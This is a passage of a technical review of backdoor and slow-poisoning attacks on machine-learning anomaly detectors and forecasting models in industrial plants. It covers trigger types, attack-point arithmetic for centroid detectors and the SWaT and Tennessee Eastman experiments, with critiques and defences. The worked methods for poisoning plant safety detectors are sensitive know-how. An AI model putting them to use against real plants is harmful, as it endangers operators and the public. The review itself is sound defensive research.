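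### Signals, operating conditions and representations

Tim and Kuniyilh sort the triggers for IoT systems into signal patterns, operating conditions and patterns in the model's internal representation. A signal pattern is a shape in the readings, such as a particular frequency in a machine's vibration or the ripple on the tank's level signal. The attacker has to add the ripple at the moment of the attack.

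*Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) uses a small neural network to generate a different trigger pattern for each signal, so defenders have no constant pattern to search for. The attack worked on models that identify people by their gait or recognize their activities, and the standard defences tested against it largely failed. However, human movement is only a rough proxy for the behaviour of a pump or a turbine.

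An operating condition is a legitimate but rare plant state, such as unusually high load or a seldom-used maintenance mode. The tank's trigger could be night-time operation on the backup pump with the outlet valve shut for servicing. This trigger can occur without falsified readings, so a filter that looks for abnormal inputs has nothing to reject.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act by trial and reward, call these in-distribution triggers. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021) introduced an attack that uses them and hypothesized that they are harder to detect. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) described them as conditions that are within the expected range of the environment but extremely rare, and noted that hardly anyone had followed up the idea.

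A backdoor triggered by an operating condition might survive retraining well. Suppose a backdoored detector gives the wrong answer only when an overflow happens at night while the plant is running on its backup pump. Clean data will probably never include an overflow under those conditions, so no new example would directly contradict the backdoor. But if the plant runs on the backup pump only three nights a year, the attacker has few genuine examples to poison and only three chances a year to use the backdoor.

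The remaining kind involves the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which its early layers convert a window of readings. Contrastive learning trains these layers to place similar windows close together and dissimilar ones far apart. If each window were converted into only two numbers, normal minutes at the tank might cluster around (1, 1) and overflows around (5, 4). An attacker who interferes with training could cause overflows that contain the trigger to be placed at (1.2, 0.9), among the normal minutes. Tim and Kuniyilh argue that a continual learner that preserves these distances will also preserve the false placement.

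They call this a latent trigger, which is a little misleading. The attacker must still send readings that the model places in the wrong cluster, so the term describes where the model stores the association. They rate the risk of latent triggers as high for contrastive continual learning and moderate for ordinary continual learning. Their paper contains no experiments, so these ratings are the two authors' judgement.

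### What physics, noise and control loops rule out

Sensor readings from a plant constrain one another, whereas an attacker can change any pixel in a photograph independently of the others. If a tank has a floor area of 20 square metres and its pump delivers at most one cubic metre a minute, the level can rise by no more than five centimetres a minute. A trigger that raises the level reading by ten centimetres in a minute implies twice the pump's maximum flow, and a simple rule would catch it.

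Bai, Wang and Li (2022), in *Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization*, set out the equivalent constraints for a power grid. Voltages and currents must obey Ohm's law, power and voltage readings must satisfy the power-flow equations, and every value must stay within the equipment's limits. Grid operators also compare each reading with an estimate of the whole grid's state, so the false values must be consistent with one another. The attacker therefore starts with the desired change in the model's input and works backwards to sensor readings that could produce it. Changing only one input value leaves the attacker considerable freedom in choosing those readings.

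Noise and the small size of the data also make backdoor attacks harder. In *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out that a series of readings has far fewer values than an image, so a fixed pattern is more noticeable. They also found that classifiers learn simple triggers poorly because the clean signal tends to overwhelm them during training. To address this, they train a trigger generator and the classifier together and limit the disturbance to 10 percent of the signal's range.

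That limit may be too generous for a plant. If the tank's level normally moves between 1.5 and 3 metres, 10 percent of the range is 15 centimetres. A decent level sensor might have one centimetre of noise, and an operator watching the display could well notice a disturbance 15 times larger.

The controller reacts to a trigger that enters at the sensor, which further complicates the attack. If the false readings exceed 3 metres, the PLC stops the pump, and the readings that follow no longer fit the pattern the attacker planned. False readings that enter after the controller reach only the supervisory system, where they can hide a manipulation already under way, as *No Need to Know Physics* (2020) notes. The attacker must also send each false reading as soon as it is due, and so must choose its value before knowing the true readings that will surround it.

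An attacker also rarely controls every sensor the model uses. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tested backdoor attacks on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with an attacker who could alter what the camera saw but not the robot's other sensor data. Fixed triggers often failed, and triggers that varied at random did better. A tank detector that reads flow and pump current as well as level would pose a similar problem, since the same false level would appear with different flow and current readings each time.

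### Forecasting models

Forecasting models, which predict the next readings from recent ones, are unusually easy to poison from a sensor. They are trained to match whatever the sensor reported next, so an attacker who falsifies a stretch of readings supplies both the trigger and the target output. Fault classifiers, by contrast, need labels, which usually come from engineers or a laboratory.

A single stretch of falsified readings also appears in many training examples, because the training software slides a window along the series one step at a time. If the model takes L steps as input and predicts the next H, then L + H + k − 1 windows contain at least part of a stretch of k falsified readings. With 12 input steps, 12 predicted steps and 11 falsified readings, that is 34 windows.

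In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) present what they describe as the first backdoor attack on forecasting with several variables. They attacked three forecasting models, using three datasets of road traffic, one of weather and one from electricity transformers. The attacker poisons 3 percent of the time steps in 30 percent of the variables. A generator network produces each trigger from the readings just before it, and a fixed target pattern follows, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall. After training, the model should predict that pattern whenever a trigger appears.

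The main measure is the average gap between the forecast and the target pattern, so a smaller gap means a stronger attack. On one traffic dataset, the gap was 35.6 for clean models and 17.5 for backdoored ones. Across the five datasets, it shrank by 44 to 84 percent. Errors on ordinary inputs changed little in most cases, rising from 17.3 to 18.2 on the same traffic dataset.

The elaborate generator contributed less than these figures suggest. Random triggers alone reduced the gap on the same dataset to 22.0, about three-quarters of the full improvement, and on another traffic dataset a simpler method matched BackTime exactly. These results seem to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that models learn simple triggers poorly, but that study covered classification, where the model doesn't have to reproduce a whole sequence.

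A small gap also doesn't prove that the trigger caused the forecast, because a poisoned model might drift towards the target pattern on all inputs. In *The Target Betrays the Trigger*, Obioma, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore subtract the attack's success rate without the trigger from its success rate with it. If a model produces the target in 80 of 100 triggered windows and in 30 of 100 ordinary ones, the implanted effect is 0.5. They reran BackTime on five datasets and six model designs and measured an average effect of 0.644, so the trigger does change the forecasts. Their defence, which relabels suspicious training data, cut the average to 0.013.

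Obioma and colleagues also note that a trigger can change the forecast of a model with no backdoor, much as Nguyen and colleagues found with images. If the tank's level suddenly rises, any good forecasting model will predict a higher level.

Lin and colleagues tested whether two anomaly detectors could find the poisoned stretches. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a random tampered stretch as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65. When another team later ran the same detectors on BackTime's output, the detectors averaged 0.60 to 0.80 on three transformer datasets, so how easily BackTime can be detected depends on the data.

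*BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to control forecasts much further ahead. This is difficult because a trigger's influence fades over hundreds of steps, and a small share of poisoned samples has little effect on training among the clean ones. BadTime spreads the trigger over several related variables and places each piece at the delay where that variable best predicts the target. For example, a change in temperature may affect electricity demand only hours later. BadTime also gives the poisoned samples extra weight during training.

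BadTime's attacker therefore has to run the training, as a dishonest cloud service could, whereas BackTime's attacker only tampers with data. Xiang and colleagues compared the two attacks on seven datasets and six models, with forecasts of 96 steps. The average gap between the forecast and the target pattern was 0.725 for clean models, 0.673 under BackTime and 0.288 under BadTime. BadTime raised the error on clean inputs by only 0.7 percent. Xiang and colleagues present the smaller gap as a 57 percent improvement over BackTime, but some of the improvement must come from the attacker's greater access.

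The most striking claim, that the attack can control a forecast over 720 steps (30 days of hourly readings), is based on tests of one model on one dataset. The gap between the forecast and the attacker's pattern was 0.505, compared with 0.857 under BackTime and 0.960 for a clean model, so the attack moved the forecast about halfway to that pattern.

Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned the backdoored model on clean data, and theirs is one of the few papers on how a sensor backdoor responds to further training. They scored removal from 0 percent, when the backdoor was intact, to 100 percent, when the model was as far from the target pattern as a clean model. Fine-tuning on half of the original training data removed 86 to 95 percent of the backdoor on three datasets. Using a tenth of the data removed 29 to 65 percent, and using a twentieth removed 18 to 52 percent.

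A week or two of new readings is closer to the smaller amounts of data, so a plant that updates an old model on that much might leave much of a backdoor in place after one update. Repeated updates could still weaken it. If each removed 30 percent of what was left, only about 3 percent would remain after ten updates. Whether removal compounds this way is unknown, because the team fine-tuned only once and used data from the original training period, with no drift.

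### Fault detection in simulated power grids

Bai and colleagues tested their physics-constrained attack on models that locate faults in a power grid. The data came from a simulation of a standard test grid with 68 buses, the junctions where lines meet. The dataset contained 1,642 samples in 87 classes, one for normal operation and the rest for faults at different locations. The attacker wanted the model to assign every fault sample containing the trigger to the same wrong location, which in a real grid could send a repair crew to a healthy line.

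With 10 percent of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 98.4 percent of the time on average against each of three types of model. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.04 percentage points for a fully connected neural network, 1.8 points for a convolutional network and 9.3 points for a support vector machine. The attacker could also change the fault labels, which someone tampering with a sensor usually can't do. Bai and colleagues designed the attack to account for the grid's bad-data check, but they don't report how many triggered samples would have passed it.

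In *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jean and Kuniyilh (2026) attacked a more modern detector, using simulated overvoltages and voltage drops on a test grid with 123 buses. The detector uses contrastive learning to match a graph of the grid's readings with a written description such as "no fault". The attack works by moving faulty readings close to the description of a healthy grid, which makes this study the closest to a practical test of a latent trigger.

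A trigger generator alters part of the "no fault" training data while leaving its labels correct. It trains alongside the detector and learns to make small changes that the detector associates with "no fault". To use the backdoor, the attacker runs faulty readings through the same generator.

Jean and Kuniyilh measure performance by the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of faults that the detector finds. A perfect detector scores 1. On ordinary data, the clean model scored 0.88 and the backdoored one 0.84. On triggered data, the scores for the fault classes fell as the poisoned share rose, while the score for "no fault" stayed steady. They conclude that the attack works even with 10 percent poisoning, but they present the triggered results only as plots, without exact values.

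Jean and Kuniyilh write that a backdoor in such a system must respect the laws of physics. Yet the generator's training rewards only small changes and the desired answer, and doesn't enforce the power-flow equations. The older study by Bai and colleagues is more careful on this point. Jean and Kuniyilh also don't report how a clean detector handles the triggered data, so some of the errors may come from evasion rather than the backdoor. They leave defences to future work.

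### A backdoor in a continually trained detector

The June 2026 experiment by Salish and Kuniyilh comes closest to directly testing a backdoor in a continually trained IoT model. Their detector learns with Synaptic Intelligence, which penalizes changes to parameters that helped reduce the loss on earlier tasks. The attack targets the method's estimates of which parameters are important. A trigger generator learns to produce data that moves those parameters in the same direction as normal data does, so that the learner treats the trigger as a feature of normal data.

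The data came from CIC-IDS-2018, a public collection of about a million records of network traffic, gathered from 420 machines and 30 servers. It contains benign traffic and eight kinds of attack, which were merged into a single "anomalous" class for the experiment. The trigger appeared only in benign traffic during training and only in attacks during testing, to see whether the detector would let those attacks through.

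Without a backdoor, the detector had an F1 score of 0.94 on clean data. With 5, 10, 15 and 20 percent of the benign training data poisoned, the paper's table gives clean-data scores of 0.87, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93. Oddly, the score fell less when more data was poisoned. Salish and Kuniyilh say that the trigger preserves accuracy because it follows the path of normal training, but this doesn't explain why poisoning only 5 percent lowered the score most. The text also gives the score at 20 percent as 0.91, which contradicts the 0.93 in the table.

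On triggered attacks, the F1 score was about 0.7 at 20 percent poisoning. This is not an attack success rate, but a rough conversion is possible. If P is precision and R is recall, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the detector raises no false alarms (P = 1), then R = F1 / (2 − F1), and a score of 0.7 means that it catches 54 percent of the triggered attacks and misses 46 percent. A score of 0.93 on clean data means that it misses 13 percent of attacks even without a trigger, so the backdoor would add about 33 percentage points to the miss rate. Different assumptions about false alarms would change these numbers, but this backdoor looks much weaker than the near-perfect ones on the simulated 68-bus grid.

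The bigger problem is that the experiment involves little continual learning. Salish and Kuniyilh use "class" and "task" interchangeably, so the detector's first task is normal traffic and its second is anomalous traffic. The change between tasks doesn't represent sensor ageing or seasonal variation. The paper reports no series of later clean updates, so we can't tell whether the backdoor would last a month or a year. It also tests no defence, and it uses office-style network traffic, which involves no industrial equipment such as pumps or tanks.

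The experiment also does not test the paper's wider argument about replay and reused representations, because it includes neither, and it has no ordinary retrained model for comparison. The results support only the narrower claim that an attacker with deep access to training can plant a moderately effective backdoor in a detector that uses Synaptic Intelligence. This paper, the taxonomy and the 123-bus study also appear to share a co-author, so they are not three independent pieces of evidence for the same danger.

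### What a convincing test would need

An experiment that settled the question would start with data with real drift, recorded from the same equipment over months or years. Researchers would plant the backdoor once, cut off the attacker's access and then run dozens of clean updates. A plant that followed the Merck team's recommendation to retrain every five batches would update about 36 times a year, so even a test with 15 updates covers less than half a year.

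The image study by Li and colleagues is the best existing template for the measurements. They plotted the backdoor's success rate after every update, averaged the results over five separately trained models, and counted a backdoor as surviving while its success rate stayed above 50 percent. A threshold of 5 percent might suit a chemical plant better, since an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need the backdoor to work every time.

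Showing that the success rate is below a low threshold requires many trials. If none of 20 triggered tests succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The plot should also include the two controls from the forecasting work, a clean model tested with the trigger and a backdoored model tested without it.

With a physical simulator, the trigger would pass through the controller, so researchers could see whether false readings made the PLC stop the pump early and whether the tank eventually overflowed. They can't see either by replaying stored data. The table compares the studies on these points.

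| Study | Data | Clean updates after the attack | Physical process | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Recorded traffic, weather and transformer data | None | None | Two anomaly detectors |
| Xiang and colleagues | Recorded power, weather and currency data | One round of fine-tuning, without drift | None | Two anomaly detectors, pruning and fine-tuning |
| Bai and colleagues | Simulated grid faults | None | Simulated, but does not react to the trigger | None |
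| Jean and Kuniyilh | Simulated voltage faults | None | Simulated, but does not react to the trigger | None |
| Salish and Kuniyilh | Recorded network traffic | None reported | None | None |
| Li and colleagues | Images with artificial drift | Up to 15 | None | Adjusted learning rates |

The defender should adapt as well. A fixed detector that fails against a new trigger may succeed after a small change, and an attacker who knows about that change may get around it again. Obioma and colleagues tested the attacker's side of this by giving the attacker their complete defence to practise against. The defence still identified 351 of the 352 data channels the attacker had poisoned. None of the studies in the table gave either side a second move, though both would have many over years of retraining.

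### Whether anyone does this in practice

The research papers do little to show that anyone will use a backdoor against an industrial plant. Jean and Kuniyilh justify their work by the harm an attack could cause, as do Salish and Kuniyilh, but neither paper cites a case in which one happened. Li and colleagues write that people in industry consider backdoors the most worrying attack on machine learning, citing a 2020 paper by Kumar and colleagues. That worry is a reason to study backdoors, but it isn't evidence of how often such attacks happen.

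*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion attacks which look strong in the laboratory are hard to carry out on real networks, especially against models that retrain. Its tests used periodic retraining on recent data, much as a plant would. The argument applies only partly to backdoors. Retraining changes the model that the attacker prepared for, but it also brings in new data, which the attacker could poison.

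The effort required is probably the better argument that backdoor attacks are rare. The intruders in the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers were using tools that can write to a PLC's memory. Someone with that access may be able to open a valve directly, without months of preparation and a trigger that has to survive every update. A backdoor is worth the trouble mainly to an attacker who needs to keep the detector from raising an alarm while the damage happens, or who can reach the training data but not the controller.

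A shortage of known cases would be weak evidence that these attacks are rare. A detector that misses an overflow because of a backdoor leaves the same record as one that misses it because of a worn sensor or a badly chosen threshold. Investigators have little chance of telling these causes apart unless they keep the old model and its training data, and the next scheduled update may overwrite the model before anyone looks.

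## Slow poisoning of detectors that retrain on their own data

In slow poisoning, an attacker who keeps control of a sensor through many updates may not need a trigger. They can falsify the readings slightly, wait for the detector to retrain on them, and repeat with slightly larger changes until the detector accepts the signal they want to use. Researchers worked out the mathematics of the simplest case between 2006 and 2010, and most of the industrial evidence comes from one group's experiments on a small water-treatment plant and a simulated chemical plant.

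### The self-retraining loop

Kravchik and colleagues assume that a plant retrains its detector only on readings that raised no alarm. This keeps obvious faults and attacks out of the training data, but it means the detector selects its own training data. When it learns from readings near the edge of what it accepts, that edge moves, and readings it would have rejected last month can enter the next training set.

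The tank's detector raises an alarm when the reported level differs from the predicted one by more than 0.3 metres, and the overflow attack produces a gap of 3.1 metres. Suppose the attacker starts by reporting a level 0.25 metres below the prediction whenever the pump runs with the outlet shut, which raises no alarm, and the next retraining lowers the prediction for that situation by 0.2 metres. The attacker can now report a level 0.45 metres below the original prediction without raising an alarm. If each round has the same effect, the prediction is 2.8 metres lower after 14 rounds, and the gap for the overflow attack falls to 0.3 metres, which is too small to trigger the alarm. Each false reading along the way was within 0.25 metres of the prediction at the time, so only a comparison with a much older version of the detector would reveal the full 2.8-metre shift.

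After slow poisoning, the detector accepts one false signal chosen by the attacker, as it would with a backdoor. But the signal needs no trigger, so a sensor fault that produced the same readings would also pass. An engineer who replayed a recording of the overflow attack after every update would notice if the recording no longer raised an alarm. The same test would miss a backdoor that needs a ripple on the signal.

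Real drift in a system's data can hide slow poisoning. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) describes an indoor farm whose detector retrains on recent data to follow crop growth and seasonal heating. An attacker could add small shifts to these changes until the detector accepts a harmful spike in humidity. This is a threat scenario, not an experiment. Distinguishing an attacker's shifts from real drift is a separate problem, which drift detectors are meant to solve.

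### A detector with one centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how much false data such an attack needs. Their detector averages past data points to get a centre, and accepts a new point if it lies within a set distance of that centre. The attacker wants it to accept a target point further away. At each step, the attacker's best choice is a point on the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target, because that moves the centre as far as possible without raising an alarm.

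If the detector keeps every point it has accepted, the average includes more points each time and each new one counts for less. The first attack point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points, the centre has moved D radii, where

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≈ ln(1 + i/n)

Solving for i gives the number of attack points needed:

i ≈ n(e^D − 1)

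Nelson and Joseph had already found this exponential growth in 2006. Kloft and Laskov proved it another way and extended the analysis to detectors that hold n constant, for example by letting each new point replace an average one. Every attack point then moves the centre by r/n, so the attacker needs only

i = nD

Suppose the tank's detector looks only at the gap between the reported level and the level calculated from the flow meters. The gap is normally zero, and the detector accepts anything up to 0.3 metres. For a gap of 0.9 metres to pass, the centre must move 0.6 metres, or two radii. With n = 1,000 and one reading a minute, this takes about 6,400 attack points (four and a half days) if the detector keeps every point, and 2,000 (about 33 hours) if it replaces average points. The full overflow attack has a gap of 3.1 metres, so the centre must move 9.33 radii. This would take more than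 21 years against the first detector and six and a half days against the second.

| Distance the centre must move, in radii | Attack points if the detector keeps every point | Attack points if each replaces an average one | Smallest share of the data the attacker must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 | 33 percent |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 6,389 | 2,000 | 67 percent |
| 5 | 147,413 | 5,000 | 83 percent |
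| 9.33 | About 11.3 million | 9,333 | 90 percent |

The first three columns assume that the attacker supplies every new reading, while the last one comes from the limit discussed below.

Keeping every data point is much safer, but it defeats the purpose of retraining, because the detector then barely responds to 1,000 new readings, whether an attacker faked them or a worn pump produced them.

Many plants would probably use a sliding window that drops the oldest data, like the fixed window in the Merck study. Kloft and Laskov treat this as essentially equivalent to replacing average points. In the example with D = 2, the sliding window is worse for the defender, because by the same arithmetic the attacker needs only about 1,160 points instead of 2,000. The first readings to leave the window are genuine ones from near the old centre, so their removal also helps the attacker.

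They also tested a rule that replaces the stored point nearest to the new one. The attack still progressed in proportion to the number of points injected, although this rule might be expected to preserve the variety of the data. In data with many dimensions, the attack progressed faster than under average replacement. They then tried the rule on real web requests, with 250 stored training points and 20 kinds of web attack. Overwriting at most 35 percent of the stored points was enough to get each kind of attack accepted.

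### When genuine data pulls back

Those calculations change when the attacker supplies only a share ν of the new data. On average, each new point then pushes the centre towards the target by ν/n radii, while genuine points pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The push stays constant but the pull grows with D, so the centre stops where the two are equal:

D = ν/(1 − ν)

Kloft and Laskov prove that an attacker who supplies a fraction ν of the training data can move the detector's centre by an average of at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. With 5 percent of the data, the limit is 0.053 radii. Moving the centre two radii on average takes at least two-thirds of the data.

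This first bound assumes that the detector keeps accepting genuine points even after the centre has moved away from them. In practice, some would fall outside the accepted region, raise false alarms and stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the operator restores a safe version of the detector and switches off learning. The bound becomes

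D ≤ (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

The test on web traffic agreed closely with the theory. The calculated share of traffic an attacker would need ranged from about 5 to 15 percent across the 20 attacks. These shares are small because the attacks began close to the edge of the accepted region, at most 0.18 radii outside it. One attack had a predicted minimum of 15.2 percent, and in simulation it failed when the attacker supplied 14 percent of the traffic and succeeded at 16 percent.

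An attacker can't stop thousands of honest users from sending requests to a busy website, but a plant may have only one level sensor in a tank, and an attacker who controls it supplies all of its readings. The attacker's share of the data, ν, is then 1, and the bound gives no protection. The bound does limit an attacker who can falsify readings only part of the time. Falsifying them for one hour a day affects about 4 percent of the data, which could shift the detector's centre for the tank by 1.3 centimetres on average. To shift it by two radii, the attacker would have to falsify the readings for at least 16 hours a day.

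The false-alarm limit also depends on having genuine data to test the detector on. Once the tank detector's centre has moved to a gap of 0.6 metres, the detector accepts gaps from 0.3 to 0.9 metres and raises an alarm at zero, the normal value. Those alarms would not occur while the attacker controlled the sensor, but they would start as soon as genuine readings returned. Testing each update on old, trusted readings would reveal the problem earlier.

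Slow poisoning can be harder to notice in a neural network than in a detector with one centre, because the network can learn to accept a distant attack while still accepting the old normal data. A detector with one centre has to start rejecting that data to accept the attack.

### The water-treatment experiments

Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested slow poisoning on an autoencoder. Their data came from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The dataset contains 51 sensor and equipment signals, recorded every second for seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. Ten of the attacks falsified a sensor and suited the experiment.

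The researchers wrote two programs to generate the false training data. One interpolates, moving the false signal part of the way towards the target and taking a smaller step if the detector raises an alarm. The other works backwards through the training process to estimate which change in the false data would do most to make the target acceptable. An attack counted as hidden only if neither it nor normal data raised an alarm after retraining.

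Neither program could hide any of the ten attacks at full size. When Kravchik and Shabtai reduced the false signals, four of the ten went undetected. One of the four needed no poisoning because its reduced signal was already below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the detector's input stopped the other three. Kravchik and Shabtai concluded that detectors based on physical behaviour "cannot easily be manipulated" and recommended giving them more sensors.

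In 2021, with Battista Biggio as a third author, the same researchers reported nearly the opposite. Their new paper covers seven of the ten SWaT attacks, all of which falsify a water level. It assumes that the attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector. When the detector read only two time steps at once, the interpolation program hid all seven attacks. Across four sequence lengths, from two to 30 steps, it succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and length, and the other program succeeded in 20. The successful attacks needed between one and 39 poisoned stretches of data.

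Interpolation failed three times, always on an attack that lowers the tank's reported level by a millimetre a second until the tank overflows. The signal starts out close to the expected values. At the normal threshold, one or two poisoned stretches of data were enough to hide the attack. Interpolation failed only after the team halved the threshold and lengthened the sequences.

### What changed between 2020 and 2021

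The 2021 paper doesn't cite the 2020 result or explain the reversal, so the reasons have to come from comparing the two methods.

The largest change is in the attacks. In 2020, the researchers used the false readings recorded in SWaT, many of which lie far outside the normal range. In one attack, the false reading was 1.814 on a scale where the highest normal level was 1. The three attacks missing from the 2021 paper include two in which a flow sensor's readings deviated by more than 20 times its normal range. The 2021 team simulated the other seven by making similar changes to normal data, because SWaT doesn't record the true levels during an attack. These changes were between 0.83 and 1 times the sensor's normal range.

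The team also changed the scale of the data, which may matter. The 2021 network cannot output a value above 1, so the team scaled normal readings to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, leaving room above them. In 2020, normal readings ran from 0 to 1. Both papers take their network from the same earlier work, so the 2020 version may have had the same output limit. If it did, it could never have predicted a level close enough to 1.814 to prevent an alarm, however it was trained.

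Tests on artificial waves fit this explanation. In the 2020 paper, the waves peaked at 1, and neither program could hide a significant attack that went above the peak. In the 2021 paper, they peaked at 0.5, and attacks above the peak succeeded up to the network's limit. Some of the resilience in the 2020 paper may therefore have come from how the data was scaled. But scaling wouldn't explain the attacks that lowered a reading, and neither paper tests the changes separately.

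Adding sensors protected the 2021 detector less than it had the 2020 one. For two attacks on the first tank, the 2021 detector used the same four signals that had stopped the poisoning in 2020, but interpolation still succeeded at every sequence length. The 2021 network also trained until its error fell to 0.001, instead of 0.01 as in 2020. Sequence length can't explain why the 2020 detector was more resistant, because it read only two time steps at once, which was the easiest setting to poison in 2021.

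A single successful attack in the later paper is enough to disprove a general claim that these detectors are immune to poisoning. The paper is weaker evidence of how often real attacks would succeed, because the team chose the attacks, simulated the signals and gave the attacker complete knowledge.

### What raised resistance, and what it cost

A lower alarm threshold made poisoning harder in the 2021 experiments. The attacker must avoid triggering the alarm with any false reading, so a lower threshold requires smaller steps and a detector that predicts the final attack more closely. Lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1, on a scale where the normal range is 1, increased the number of poisoned stretches needed and made some attacks fail.

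On SWaT, the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing any false alarms. But SWaT contains only seven days of normal operation, and a threshold that suits one week may cause false alarms when the season changes or a sensor ages. Because the detector retrains only on readings that pass, a strict threshold could also prevent it from learning the real changes that retraining is for.

Longer input sequences also helped, because a false reading has to fit the readings before and after it in every overlapping sequence. The table gives the number of poisoned stretches that interpolation needed for the four attacks tested at the normal threshold. The last column is the unpoisoned detector's F1 score on all the SWaT attacks.

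| Time steps read at once | High level, second tank (attack 7) | High level, second tank (attack 32) | High level, first tank (attack 33) | Low level, first tank (attack 36) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Not reported |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.826 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 35 | 0.831 |
| 30 | 15 | 5 | 19 | 32 | 0.828 |

A detector that read one time step at a time scored 0.846, so the longer sequences in the table lowered the score by about 2 percent. That drop is small for a defence that often made the attack several times longer, but interpolation still succeeded in every case in the table.

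The team's third idea was to run two detectors, one using short sequences and one using long ones, and raise an alarm if either detected an anomaly. On artificial waves, an attack of a given size needed eight poisoned stretches against the short-sequence detector, five against the long-sequence one, and 62 against both together. The team didn't test the pair on SWaT.

These measures slow the attack, which helps the defender because operators have more chances to notice it and normal changes in the plant can make earlier false data useless. In the tests on artificial waves, the poisoned data often had to be several times larger than the original training set. Without a time limit, though, the programs could make the detector accept almost any attack that its output range allowed.

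Rules based on physics can limit poisoning in a different way, because they don't have to change when the detector retrains. In tests on SWaT and another water testbed, *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) found that attackers did substantially less damage when their false data had to obey known relations between sensors.

### When the plant reacts

The SWaT experiments replay stored data, so they don't show how the controller would react to false readings. In the 14-round example, the reading is 1.05 metres too low by the fifth round. The tank's PLC stops the pump at a reported 3 metres, so the pump would keep running until the real level passed 4 metres. The tank would overflow nine rounds before the end of the attack, perhaps before the attacker was ready.

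*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem using the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant that makes two liquid products from four gases. The plant has 41 measurements, and the paper's version has 20 controllers that keep the process steady. If a pressure, temperature or liquid level crosses a safety limit, the plant shuts down. The attacker falsifies one flow sensor and tries to cause a shutdown elsewhere in the plant without setting off an early alarm.

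Finding suitable attacks was difficult because the controllers corrected small and medium disturbances, while large ones shut the plant down at once. After an extensive search, the team settled on four. In one, false sensor readings show too much liquid leaving a separator, so a controller partly closes the valve and liquid builds up behind it. When the false readings stop, the controller receives the true flow reading, which is too low, and opens the valve. The rush of liquid then overfills the next vessel.

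Poisoning the detector beforehand disturbed the same controllers. Their reactions changed other signals, which set off alarms the attacker hadn't planned for. The false data also made the plant more likely to shut down early. The same attack could succeed or fail depending on when it began.

To cope with this, the team gave the attacker two more models. The first predicted how the other signals would react to the false data. The second predicted whether the plant would shut down, and was trained on between 518 and 19,537 simulated cases, depending on the attack. With these models, interpolation hid all four attacks using between four and 11 poisoned stretches. Three attacks raised no alarms. The fourth raised 71, down from 349 before the poisoning, but these came just before the shutdown, too late to be useful. The program that works backwards through training was too unpredictable to use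 in the simulator.

Dynamic control therefore made poisoning harder to prepare, but it didn't stop any of the four attacks. This result isn't a general success rate, because the team had searched for attacks that would work. An intruder would also need a good simulation of the plant, or would have to experiment on the real one, where a mistake could cause the shutdown they wanted to delay.

The 2022 paper also used artificial waves to test attackers who know less. Its results table shows 16 successful attacks against a detector trained with ordinary gradient descent. The same false data worked in 13 of these cases when the defender switched to a second training method, and in nine with a third. The paper's text compares the 13 and nine with 32 successes instead of 16, which makes the attacks look half as transferable as in the table.

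Changing the type of network was a much better defence. False data designed for an autoencoder failed in all 70 tests against a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns along the signal. The data reduced the gap that the convolutional network measured by about as much as it had for the autoencoder, but never by enough to hide the attack. An attacker who knew about the convolutional network could presumably design data for it, so the defence depends partly on keeping the network type secret.

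### Other detectors and the lack of replication

No independent team appears to have repeated the self-retraining experiments. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work on poisoned industrial detectors, and the only studies of online retraining it cites are the 2021 and 2022 papers. The nearest recent follow-up is the 2026 paper's own experiment, in which the team added SWaT attack data, equal to 1 to 10 percent of the clean data, to the normal training data of 11 detectors and trained each detector once.

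The damage depended heavily on the detector. A sequence-reading autoencoder had the best F1 score on clean data, 0.88, but fell to 0.44 with 1 percent attack data added. An autoencoder that reads one moment at a time declined more slowly, from 0.87 to 0.57 at 10 percent. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that summarizes the signals by a few weighted sums, started at 0.81 and lost at most 0.045.

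This experiment doesn't establish that PCA would resist slow poisoning, because the false data never had to pass the detector's alarm and wasn't designed to move a particular model step by step. Most of the detectors also had an unusually hard test. Ozbek and colleagues divided the readings at random, so an attack reading inserted into the training data could come from a second before or after one in the test data. A detector that compares each reading with its nearest neighbours would then find an almost exact match, which may partly explain why the performance of such detectors fell so steeply.

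## Telling real change in a plant from manipulation

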